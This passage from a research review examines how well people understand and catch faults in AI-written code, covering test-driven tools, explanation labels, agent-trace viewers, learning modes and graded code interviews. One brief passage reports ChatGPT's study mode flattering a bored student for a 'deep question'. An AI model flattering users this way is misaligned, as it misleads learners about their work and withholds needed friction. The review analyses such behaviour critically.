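Stepping through output can also make errors harder to correct. When a user changed an early step, the system regenerated every later step and discarded the user's edits to those steps. Some participants avoided corrections for this reason, and one worried about having to reread everything after each small change. People will probably learn to leave early mistakes alone if fixing them means redoing later work.

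### Showing what the code does when it runs

Programmers can also check code by running it, but many don't bother if they have to add print statements and rerun the program for each suggestion. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built an editor that runs AI-written code continuously and shows the current values beside each line. The editor provides a walk-through without comprehension checks.

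In one task, participants had to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a text and, in a tie, return the pair that comes first alphabetically. An AI might finish its solution like this:

```python
# In a tie, choose the pair that comes first alphabetically
for pair, n in counts.items():
    if n >= best:
        winner, best = pair, n
```

Suppose `best` starts at 0 and the text is "banana". The pairs "an" and "na" both occur twice, so the answer should be "an", which appears first. The code replaces the selected pair whenever a later pair has the same count, so it returns "na". In the live editor, the user would see both counts and the wrong result next to the loop without running anything.

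Seventeen people did two tasks, choosing among five AI suggestions in each. Eight people had live values and nine did not. None of the suggestions was correct for the letter-pair task, and two were correct for the other task, calculating statistics in a table of dogs.

Three people without live values accepted a faulty solution to the letter-pair task, and three ran out of time on the other task before they could tell which suggestions were right. Nobody with live values failed in either way. Ferdowsi and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either task (p = .206 for each). But the six failures came from five people, so five of the nine participants without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. A test on those counts gives a p-value of about .03. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, and it combines people who trusted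 bad code with people who couldn't decide, so it is mainly a reason to repeat the experiment with more participants.

Live values had no clear effect on the time people took. On the dog task, the typical participant with live values was 35 seconds faster than the typical participant without them. On the letter-pair task, the typical participant with live values was almost four minutes slower, but some of the quickest participants had stopped checking too soon. When the researchers left out people who had submitted a wrong answer, the typical participant with live values was ten seconds faster.

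Running code has since become part of other tools. *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (Bhat, Bui and Guo, 2026) describes an editor for software tutorials in which writers can run AI-written examples inside the document. Sixteen people who used both the editor and their usual tools tested examples as they drafted in the editor, but postponed or skipped testing with their usual tools. They were also more confident in the tutorials they wrote with the editor, but that doesn't mean those tutorials had fewer mistakes.

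### Agreeing on tests before seeing the code

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that instead makes the user say what the program should do in a particular case before it shows any code.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. TiCoder has a language model write several versions of the function and several tests, and runs every version on every test. It then shows the programmer one test, for instance that the list 1, 2, 4, 6 should give 0. If the programmer agrees, TiCoder discards every version that gives a different answer. If the programmer disagrees, it discards the versions that give 0. After a few questions, the programmer sees the remaining versions and the approved tests.

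TiCoder picks the test that divides the versions most evenly. With five versions, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3, while one that only one version passes scores 1/4. The first test is better because it eliminates at least two versions whatever the user answers.

Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, picking the correct program out of five or saying that none was correct. In one condition they saw all five immediately. In another they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and in the third they supplied the expected output themselves.

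| | No tests | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 5 min 28 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Only the improvement from judging tests was statistically significant (reported p = .001), and none of the differences in time was. The averages in the paper best fit 6 correct choices out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17, so participants apparently didn't use the three versions equally often, although the design intended them to. A simple comparison of the first two counts gives a p-value of about .02, which is weaker than the reported value but still fairly good evidence for such a small study.

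Part of this benefit comes from the software doing some of the checking. Someone who answered both tests correctly had only three or four programs left to choose from, so a guess would be right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%. That difference is too small to explain the whole improvement. The approved tests may also have shown people which unusual cases to try, since several people without tests had run only some of the programs or none.

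The test gave 0 as the answer for the list above, and everyone who had to judge that answer was right to accept it. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3, because they forgot that 0 was missing too. TiCoder then removed the correct program, so they could get the task right only by saying that no correct program was left. Supplying the answer revealed their misunderstanding, but TiCoder treated the answer as an instruction. It would be safer for TiCoder to show users that its own tests disagree and ask them to look again.

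The AI's tests are easier to judge when they are right. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the AI had proposed it. But in another task, both of the AI's tests were wrong, and everyone who judged them noticed the errors. One test treated "Hello_world" as only lowercase letters joined by an underscore, a mistake that is easy to see because of the capital H.

The team also tested TiCoder on two collections of programming problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems for which the first program was right rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users would gain less because they make mistakes, as they did with the missing number.

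### When explanations are helpful and when they mislead

*Ivie* (2024), another early design, is a code editor add-on that makes AI-written code easier to read by attaching a short explanation to each part of a new line. If the AI suggests blurring an image with `cv.GaussianBlur(img, (5, 5), 0)`, a note under `(5, 5)` might say that these numbers set the size of the area to average over. Longer suggestions get a summary beside each block, and the user can point at a line for details.

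Thirty-two programmers, mostly master's and doctoral students, did one five-minute image-processing task with these labels and one with an AI chat that could explain code on request. Afterwards they answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the image function they had used. With the labels, they answered faster and got 90.2% right, compared with 65.0% with the chat. Guessing would give 50%, so they seem to have known about 80% of the answers with the labels and only 30% with the chat.

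No faults were planted in the study, and it didn't measure how often people caught errors. The closest evidence is that four people finished the chat task with code that produced an error, while nobody did with the labels. But error messages are easy to see, and the more dangerous faults don't produce them. People spent 3.4 minutes looking at generated code with the labels, compared with 4.1 with the chat. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the labels made people inspect the code for longer.

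The labels come from a language model. In a test of 100 explanations of two image functions, 97 were correct. At that rate, a programmer who reads 50 a day would see one or two wrong ones. According to *Ivie*, a wrong explanation could lead to serious bugs.

One of the participants who accepted a faulty solution in the letter-pair task named "reading the comments on what it was doing" as a main reason for choosing it. A comment at the top said that the code resolved ties alphabetically, which was what the user wanted, but the code did something else. This is only one person, but it shows how an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing by repeating the request. Wrong advice misled people in a similar way in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals.

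Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an example that would probably fool more people. A website should accept only PNG images. Its code checks the type of each uploaded file but saves the file even if the check fails. The explanation "the code checks the file type" is true, but a hurried reviewer would take it to mean that the code rejects other files. Xu and colleagues propose that software should automatically compare each explanation with what the program does. They have not tested this with users, but the example shows why more detail isn't always safer. A reviewer learns more from uploading a text file and seeing whether the website keeps it.

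### Following the work of a coding agent

A coding agent may search files, run tests and edit code dozens of times before it reports that it has finished. Designers have begun to turn this history into something users can step through. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) describes Trailblazer, which presents the agent's work as a story with summaries, code snippets and a walk-through that the user can replay. Trailblazer is meant to explain both the result and the reasoning behind it. The paper describes the design but does not report how many faults users catch.

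The researchers' own tool, EvoGraph, records each prompt and the resulting code as a point on a branching diagram, so programmers can return to an earlier version or compare two. Twenty participants felt it helped them keep track of the AI's changes with less mental effort than an ordinary assistant. In earlier interviews, one programmer said such a history would help them decide which sections to check more closely. Another said they didn't care how code was produced if it worked and looked good, and would probably never open the diagram.

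*Beyond Autocomplete* (2025) proposes CopilotLens, which reconstructs an agent's plan after it has written the code. The reconstruction could cause the same problem as the misleading comment, because it may be plausible but differ from what happened. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) starts from a record of the agent's actual plans, searches, code changes and requests for permission, and lets the user intervene. That record is harder to misinterpret than a reconstruction, but much longer.

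Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, tested whether people could find faults using a tool of this kind. AgentStepper shows two conversations side by side, one between the agent's program and the language model and one between the program and its tools. The user can pause the agent, step through its actions one at a time, edit a prompt, and see how each action changed the code. A language model summarizes each event in one sentence, and the user can click to see the full text.

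Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates examined three recorded runs. Six used AgentStepper and six used the ordinary log files. In two of the runs, the agent had failed because of a bug, which participants had 12 minutes to find. People with the logs found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts (17%), and people with AgentStepper found it in 6 of 10 (60%). The AgentStepper group had only five members for these tasks because the researchers excluded someone who already knew the agents.

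The researchers call this difference significant, but on each bug, one of six people succeeded with the logs and three of five with AgentStepper, which gives a p-value of about .24 on an exact test. Pooling the two bugs lowers the p-value to about .07, but this treats two attempts by the same person as independent. The result is promising but needs a larger study.

The bugs were also in the program that runs the agent, not in code the agent had written for a user. But one of them shows that a good walk-through can help by providing evidence against the agent's account. The agent's tool reported that it had changed a file, although the file was still the same. AgentStepper shows the unchanged code as well as the success message found in the log, so users can tell that the message is false. A replay of the agent's account alone would not have included that evidence.

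### When a walk-through repays its time

A walk-through that helps people find faults may still not be worth using on every piece of output. Suppose it adds six minutes to the review of each change an agent makes, one change in ten contains a fault, and a missed fault takes three hours longer to repair later than during the review.

For 100 changes, the walk-throughs take ten extra hours. The changes contain ten faults, and catching one saves three hours. To make up for the extra time, reviewers have to catch at least 3.3 more faults than they would in an ordinary review. If ordinary reviews catch 40% of faults, walk-throughs have to catch about 73%.

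In general, to make up for the extra time spent on each change, the catch rate must rise by that time divided by the product of the fault rate and the time lost to each missed fault. The table uses the same six minutes and 40%.

| Changes with a fault | Extra cost of a missed fault | Increase needed | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 3 hours | 17 points | 57% |
| 1 in 10 | 3 hours | 33 points | 73% |
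| 1 in 20 | 3 hours | 67 points | Impossible (107%) |
| 1 in 50 | 30 hours | 17 points | 57% |

If the walk-through also causes false alarms, it has to help more to be worthwhile. Suppose it makes the reviewer suspect 5% of the correct changes, and each false alarm wastes 20 minutes. That adds an hour and a half per 100 changes. In the example with one fault in ten, the reviewer would then need an increase of 38 points instead of 33.

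Stepwise added about 45 seconds per task, and its users declared faulty results finished about 14 percentage points less often. If that difference were real, and a missed fault took three hours to fix, Stepwise would prevent about two and a half minutes of lost time per task when one result in ten is faulty. At one in 50, it would prevent about 30 seconds, less than the 45 seconds it adds. TiCoder's users took no longer than people without tests, so a system like that can be worth using even when faults are rare, provided that people answer its questions correctly.

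These estimates are probably too favourable, because participants in the data-analysis experiment knew they had to look for mistakes and found some in every task. As better models make faults rarer, it makes more sense to reserve walk-throughs for changes where a fault would be expensive, such as those that handle payments. The calculation leaves out what the reviewer learns, which could justify the time for a beginner even if the walk-through catches no faults.

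### Does understanding the output predict finding its faults?

Hutter and Pradel tested both comprehension and bug-finding in the same people. Before looking for bugs, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent tried to add income tracking to a finance program and got stuck repeating the same edit. They had to say, for example, which software packages the agent had installed and how its last four changes were related. Scores were nearly the same, typically 64% with the logs and 67% with AgentStepper, but the AgentStepper users then found bugs more than three times as often.

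A comprehension quiz alone would therefore have missed most of the tool's apparent benefit. This is weak evidence because the groups had only five and six people. The quiz questions and the bugs also came from different runs. The researchers compared groups and did not report whether people who understood more found more bugs. People who knew more about AI agents tended to score higher on the quiz, so it measured something relevant, but that may have been background knowledge that AgentStepper couldn't supply in an hour.

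The other experiments leave the same question open for different reasons. The labels in *Ivie* greatly improved programmers' comprehension, but the programmers had no hidden faults to find. TiCoder's users got much better at choosing correct code, but nobody tested whether they understood it. Students who used Sankaranarayanan's explanation gate made better repairs, but its questions had pointed them to the fault.

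People clearly need some understanding of the output to catch its errors. One participant in the data-analysis experiment asked the AI what the function `fillna()` did, then realised the code was replacing missing values with the word "Unknown", which they didn't want. Knowing what the function did was enough because they already knew what the result should look like. Someone who didn't know that could have answered a question about `fillna()` correctly and still left the error in place.

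A high score on a comprehension check is therefore modest evidence at best that someone will catch errors, and the studies don't provide enough evidence to estimate how strong the link is. The score is probably a better predictor if people have to say what the code should do in a case where it might fail, as with TiCoder's tests, than if they have to say what a line is for. Researchers could test this by giving the same people both kinds of question about AI-written programs, then having them review the programs, some with an unannounced fault, and checking which score better predicts who finds the faults.

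## Learning modes in released products, and what users do and say

Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have offered learning modes in their products. Users normally have to switch them on, and can switch them off whenever they find them annoying.

### What the modes do

Claude Code has "output styles", sets of instructions for how it responds. According to Anthropic, in the Explanatory style it does the task as usual and adds short blocks labelled "Insight" to the conversation. Each contains two or three points about the code or the reasons for a choice. The user doesn't have to respond to them.

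The Learning style adds the same notes and also has the user write some of the code. Claude writes the routine parts. When it reaches a design decision, such as how to handle errors or which data structure to use, it leaves a few lines for the user to write and marks the place with the comment `TODO(human)`.

Suppose a programmer is building a reservation system for a library. Claude might write the form and the database, then leave this function:

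```python
def next_reader(waiting):
    # TODO(human): choose who gets the returned book
    pass
```

Claude would explain in a message what is already there, what to write and what to consider. For example, the first person in the queue has a fair claim to the book, but a student with an exam next week may need it more. Claude then waits until the programmer says the code is ready, comments on it in one Insight and continues the task.

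The user has to think about an important decision and turn it into code, which is more than most comprehension checks require. But the exercise covers only the lines Claude chose to leave out. A user could write a good `next_reader` without looking at the database code. Anthropic also doesn't describe any standard that the user's lines have to meet, so this style requires an attempt but no proof of understanding.

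OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced ChatGPT's study mode, which is meant for studying in general, on 29 July 2025. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that it may ask what the user already knows or which step they would try next, and can give feedback on their answers. Google released Guided Learning for its Gemini chatbot eight days after study mode. Google's *Guided Learning in Gemini* describes a similar mixture of open-ended questions and step-by-step explanations, and Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* adds that it tests the user's knowledge.

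| Mode | What the user does | On by default? | Can the user leave it? | Does it require a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Explanatory | Reads short notes | No | Yes, from the next message | No |
| Claude Code, Learning | Writes a few lines of code | No | Yes, from the next message | No, but it waits for an attempt |
| ChatGPT study mode | Answers questions | No, unless a school or parent has turned it on | Usually | No |
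| Gemini Guided Learning | Answers questions | No | Yes | No, the user can switch to direct answers |

None of these modes works like an explanation gate. In ChatGPT on a computer, the user can leave study mode by deleting the word "Study" from the message box. McKay points out in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* that Gemini users can also easily go back to direct answers.

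Only study mode lets someone other than the user decide whether it is used. The administrator of a school's or university's ChatGPT workspace may be able to require it, and parents can schedule "Study hours" for a linked teenager's account. Even then, study mode doesn't apply in Projects, which are folders of related conversations, or in customised versions of ChatGPT. Study hours also don't affect existing conversations, so a teenager who wants a quick answer can probably get one by reopening an earlier chat.

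The modes also depend on the model following instructions. At launch, OpenAI said that study mode ran on custom system instructions, which could make its behaviour inconsistent, and that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. OpenAI still warns on its help page that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer. Anthropic notes that "nothing enforces" an output style. Tseng and colleagues had this problem with Flowcode, where the model kept writing complete code despite long instructions to leave blanks.

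A learning mode can follow its instructions and still be too accommodating. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, Furze (2025) played a bored literature student and asked what the point of the exercise was. ChatGPT praised him for asking the kind of deep question strong literature students ask. Furze thinks being this accommodating is a particular problem in a study mode, because learners sometimes need more friction.

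Claude Code's menu also includes styles for people who want less involvement. In the Proactive style, Claude makes routine decisions without asking, and in the Concise style it leaves out the step-by-step account of its work. The learning styles don't apply to everything Claude Code does. It can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are separate agents with their own instructions, and the chosen style doesn't affect most of them. Users are therefore likely to see less of the work explained when Claude delegates more of it.

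### What is known about their effect

*Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review of AI-assisted programming, reports that nobody had evaluated whether study mode or Claude Code's learning styles close the comprehension gap. It also notes that the companies released these modes months before Shen and Tamkin's experiment appeared, so the modes did not come from that experiment, although they fit its finding that people who asked for explanations did well on the quiz.

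OpenAI has since tested study mode in ordinary academic subjects. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* summarises a trial in neuroscience and microeconomics in which only the microeconomics students did better than students using traditional methods. OpenAI argues that existing measures of learning are too narrow and has developed its own, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, with the University of Tartu and a Stanford group. Durham is sceptical of a company inventing a new measure for its own product. OpenAI says a randomised trial is under way to validate the measure. None of this shows whether people who use study mode understand the code or text an AI writes for them.

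The Learning style has more in its favour in theory, because users write code at a point where several solutions are reasonable. They are also likely to make some mistakes there, and Shen and Tamkin's participants seem to have learned a good deal from theirs. To test this, researchers could have programmers build the same program in the Default, Explanatory and Learning styles, then ask them to find faults planted in their own code and in Claude's. If the Learning style helps them only with the `TODO(human)` function, it teaches a little programming but doesn't prepare people to maintain the rest of the program.

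Such a trial would still not show how many people keep the mode on when they are busy. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the coding agent, which suggests that many people would not keep it on.

### Questions before code is merged

A team can also quiz developers on their understanding of a finished change before they merge it into the shared version of the program. Until then, developers can work however they like. A wrong answer could block the merge or just prompt them to look at the change again.

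For the library system, the quiz might ask what `next_reader` returns when nobody is waiting, or which part of the code stops two people from getting the same book. With this timing, developers don't have to explain code that they will throw away ten minutes later, as they might with a gate on every insertion. But the change may have grown to thousands of lines by the time of the quiz, and developers who have finished their work have an incentive to rush through the questions.

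A human reviewer could ask the questions instead. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, suggest questions such as how an important part of the new code works, where in the files the developer's edits are, how someone could confirm by running the program that they work, and what the program would do in an unusual case. They haven't tested whether reviewers would learn anything useful from this in everyday work. The last two questions look the most promising because an AI-written summary of the change is less likely to contain the answers.

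A team that wants such a check to happen every time can't rely on an output style. For anything that has to be guaranteed, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a script that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point. Even formal rules are easy to skip under pressure. In a survey by the software company CloudBees, which *Vibe Coding* cites, 93% of organisations said they had a formal process for reviewing and releasing AI-generated code, but only 56% said they always enforced it. When such code failed in production, responsibility fell on the head of technology or engineering in 46% of organisations and on the developer who released it in 7%. Developers who don't expect to be held responsible for a fault have less reason to take a quiz seriously.

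### A course that allows AI and questions students about their code

Universities can attach a grade to the questions. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor et al., 2026) describes an introductory programming course at Utah State University in autumn 2025. The 96 students could use AI however they liked on the weekly assignments, but within 48 hours of each deadline they had to discuss their program with a teaching assistant for 15 minutes. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment grade and the code for 30%. Anyone who missed the interview got a zero for the whole assignment.

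The interviews followed a script. For a typical task, the assistant kept the source code hidden while asking about the problem, such as what had made the program difficult to test, and then having the student describe the solution in plain English. The assistant and student then opened the code, ran the program and matched each part of the student's plan to the lines that carried it out. Hiding the code makes students recall how their program works, as Roediger and Karpicke's students had to recall a passage.

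Fowles and colleagues compared the students' results on two supervised exams with those of the 2023 and 2024 classes, which had the same instructor and exam questions but weren't allowed to use AI on assignments. On the first exam, the 2025 class scored about 2% higher than both earlier classes. On the second, it scored slightly lower than the 2023 class and about 2% higher than the 2024 class. None of the differences was statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the data are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 3% on either exam. This is reasonably good evidence that the class as a whole did not do much worse.

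It is much weaker evidence that the interviews were the reason, because no class was allowed to use AI freely without facing an interview. The earlier classes had probably used AI too. A program that recorded students' typing counted every insertion of more than two characters as a paste. Pasted text made up 61.0% of the characters students entered in 2024, when the course banned AI, and 68.1% in 2025. Not all of that text came from an AI, but AI use probably changed less than the rules did.

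To make time for the interviews, the instructor also cancelled one of the three weekly classes, had students watch the lectures at home, and used the remaining classes for exercises. Other research has found that this format tends to improve learning slightly, so it could have hidden a small loss from AI. The exams were mostly multiple-choice questions on Python and on tracing short programs. They tested general skill, not whether students understood the programs they had handed in.

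One result suggests that students kept working on their code. They pasted more than the 2024 class but spent about as long on the assignments and typed about as much. Fowles and colleagues suspect that the students were preparing for the interviews, although most students said they spent less than 15 minutes on extra preparation.

An experiment that Oertel and colleagues cite suggests that announced questions could have this effect. People who relied more on an external aid did worse on an unexpected memory test. When they knew about the test in advance but still had to use the aid, the loss almost disappeared. Most of the experiments on AI-written code gave participants the quiz or repair task without warning, while the Utah students knew they would be questioned every week. Knowing in advance could matter as much as the content of the questions.

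In the end-of-course survey, 90% of respondents said the interviews motivated them to understand their code better, and 72% wanted the course to keep the interviews. The most common complaint was that some assistants were stricter than others. One student described an interview that lasted an hour and 20 minutes and made them feel stupid. The instructor has since dropped the automatic zero for a missed interview and given students more time to schedule one.

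A class of 96 needs 24 hours of interviews a week, or a little over two hours for each of the 11 teaching assistants. The course has since grown to more than 200 students with the same number of assistants, which comes to at least four and a half hours each. A university with a well-staffed tutoring centre may be able to manage that, but few companies would spend 15 minutes questioning a developer about every small change.

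### What ten developers could explain

Qiao and colleagues tested how closely professional developers' understanding matched their success at producing working code. In March 2026 they gave ten developers, each with at least three years of relevant experience, up to two hours and 15 minutes to add features to an unfamiliar application for golf competitions with roughly 67,000 lines of code. All ten used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

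The researchers ran 136 automated tests on the results. They also interviewed the developers about their process and how the new code worked. Three language models graded the answers to the first two tasks against the code each developer had submitted. The maximum score was 14 points, including six for describing the process.

| Developers | Tests passed | Explanation score | Time watching the agent work | Time viewing code |
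|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four above the median on both measures | 104.5 on average | 10.8 on average | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| One with many tests passed, poor explanation | 112 | 0 | 11.7% | Little |
| One with few tests passed, good explanation | 31 | 10 | 38.0% | 0.7% |
| Four at or below the median on both measures | 43.5 on average | 8.5 on average | 11.3% | 7.7% |

The developer in the second row said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." A manager who saw only the test results would have ranked this person among the best. The two measures agreed for eight of the ten, so this case shows that a developer can produce working code without understanding it at all, but not that this happens often.

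More surprisingly, the last column shows that the developers who explained their work well hardly ever opened the code. They spent more of their time watching the agent search and edit files, and they tested the result themselves. The developers with low explanation scores more often asked the agent to check its own work. People may be able to understand a change well enough by watching the agent make it and trying it out.

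But the sample is tiny, and one participant accounted for most of the code reading in the last row. The two groups of four differ by only 2.3 points. Part of the score depends on remembering what participants did, so someone who watched the agent closely would have an advantage even if they couldn't explain how the code works. The experiment included no planted faults, so it doesn't show whether the watchers could have repaired the code they had explained.

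### Why people's own reports can't measure comprehension

*Vibe Coding* summarises a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Microsoft researchers published in 2025. People with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

This may well describe a real habit, but the survey can't show that anybody's understanding declined. Someone who trusts an AI with routine emails may have good reason not to think hard about them. Respondents also reported their own confidence and critical thinking, so a person who likes to appear independent might overstate both. The researchers didn't examine the respondents' work, so they can't tell whether less thinking made it worse.

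Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood two programs, one they had written alone and one they had produced with AI, before searching both for planted faults. On a five-point scale, all 33 who gave ratings chose 4 or 5 for their own code, and 27 chose 4 or 5 for the AI-assisted code. Eighteen gave both programs the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. The participants then found 88.5% of the faults in their own code and 80% in the AI-assisted code.

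The ratings were somewhat informative, as in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. A rating one point higher was associated with about 20% less time per fault found (p = .041). Self-ratings can therefore roughly separate people who understand more from people who understand less, but they can't show how much anyone understands, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to a particular number of faults found, and two people with the same understanding may rate themselves differently.

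When people rate their own understanding, they also can't account for what they haven't noticed. A programmer who doesn't know that two readers might reserve the same book at the same moment will feel they fully understand the reservation code. People may also be rating something other than their understanding of the code, such as how well they know what the program is for. A test with specific questions would separate the two, but a rating combines them.

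The answers depend on how and when researchers ask. Only 12 of the 33 participants initially rated generated code lower than their own, but after the fault search all 33 agreed that they generally understand it less well. By then they had struggled with the faults, and the researchers had also told them the real purpose of the experiment, which may have suggested the expected answer.

Self-reports of behaviour have similar limits. In the Utah course, 27 of the 92 students who answered said AI had written code for them, yet about two-thirds of the characters in the class's assignments were pasted. Some of that could be code from course materials or the students' own files, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. Still, a survey alone would give a poor idea of how much code the students typed.

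Interviews are more useful for learning how people cope. In Oertel and colleagues' study, 11 participants willingly gave AI tasks that were simple, unimportant or easy to check, and were more willing to accept not fully understanding the results of those tasks. Seven avoided AI for hobby projects or when they wanted to learn something. Another seven had started asking for less code at a time, which gives them something like a walk-through without a special tool. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One had stopped once the tests passed and left the rest for later.

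### Is line-by-line understanding still possible?

Some practitioners think that tools for understanding code line by line address a problem that has already changed. In July 2026, one engineer supervised a port (a new version for another language or system) of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. The port came to 535,496 lines in 11 days. Reading eight hours a day, the engineer would have had about 0.6 seconds per line, which is too short for any comprehension check.

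*Vibe Coding* describes an even more extreme case, that of the developer Peter Steinberger, who wrote in December 2025 that he ran about a hundred coding agents at once on one codebase without stopping to read the code or follow each task. According to the review, he joined OpenAI soon afterwards to work on agents, so his later accounts come from someone with a stake in the practice.

*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) reports interviews with five software professionals. They work in more ordinary companies, but some describe the same pressure. One said that reviewing a program the AI had written in one go took three to four times as long as generating it. At that ratio, a company would need three to four hundred reviewers to keep up with a hundred agents generating code continuously.

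Another interviewee proposed a different aim, which the paper calls "operational explainability". Engineers must be able to find out how a system works and why it failed when they need to, but nobody has to know every line in advance. Logs, diagrams and a clear division into parts help. In the library system, for example, a log could record an entry such as "book 214 to reader 87, first in queue" each time somebody gets a book. If a reader complains, an engineer can look up what happened and read only the function responsible.

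Programmers already work like this with other people's code. Few have read the code of the database or operating system their programs depend on, and they open a library's source only when something goes wrong. The interviewees' teams also automate more of the checking. They write down rules for how code should look and fit together, and software rejects changes that break them.

Some of the evidence supports this view. Stolze and Strässle cite an experiment with 151 professional developers in which independent programmers later found code written with AI not significantly easier or harder to extend than code written without it. Oertel and colleagues also had people search for faults in programs they had never seen, with only a description of what the code should do. Participants still found 67% of the faults, but took about four minutes per program, compared with two and a half for the code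 they had produced with AI.

Understanding small pieces of code when the need arises can therefore take little extra time. In the same experiment, using AI saved people about ten minutes of programming time per task on average, and afterwards they searched for faults for only half a minute longer than in their own code. They also missed more faults, however, so the time saved is not a clear gain. Each program was a single method, and participants knew that something was wrong with it. In a large system, noticing that there is a fault and finding the right method to read can be most of the work.

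The case for diagnosis on demand in Stolze and Strässle's paper also comes mainly from one interviewee, who later became a co-author. Stolze and Strässle disclose this, and the first author had settled the themes and checked the interviewee's quotations without him. But five interviews can only show that some people hold this position and how they reason, not that systems built this way are easier to repair.

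Another interviewee gave the most important reply, that how much understanding is needed depends on what could go wrong. It may not matter if nobody understands the code in a prototype that a designer will throw away next week. But somebody has to understand exactly what every statement does in a database migration, which changes the structure or contents of stored data.

Diagnosis on demand works for faults that people can undo once they have found them, but some faults can't be undone. Suppose an AI writes a migration for an online shop that fills every missing delivery date with the order date. The command runs without errors and all the tests pass. A month later, someone notices that thousands of parcels seem to have arrived on the day they were ordered. The logs show which command caused this, but without a backup nobody can tell the real same-day deliveries from the invented ones.

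It also works only if the team notices problems before too much other code depends on them. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees described a project where, for several months, AI-written changes piled up faster than anyone could review them. When the design faults became visible, the team had to discard and rewrite a substantial feature. He thought they might have noticed sooner without AI, because they would have produced less code.

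Diagnosis also takes skill. Most of the beginners who had used AI freely in the VibeCheck experiment couldn't repair their own programs. Experienced engineers would do better, but two of the interviewees worried about how less experienced colleagues would acquire the necessary judgement, much as Bainbridge worried about plant operators.

Many teams will probably demand exact understanding for some changes and settle for good logs and tests for the rest. Similarly, after a series of incidents, Amazon required two people to review every change to about 335 critical systems for 90 days, according to *Vibe Coding*, although the company disputes that AI caused the failures. Choosing the systems in advance means developers don't have to judge each change separately. But a harmless-looking change elsewhere can still damage a critical system, so someone has to understand the change at least well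 enough to see that risk.
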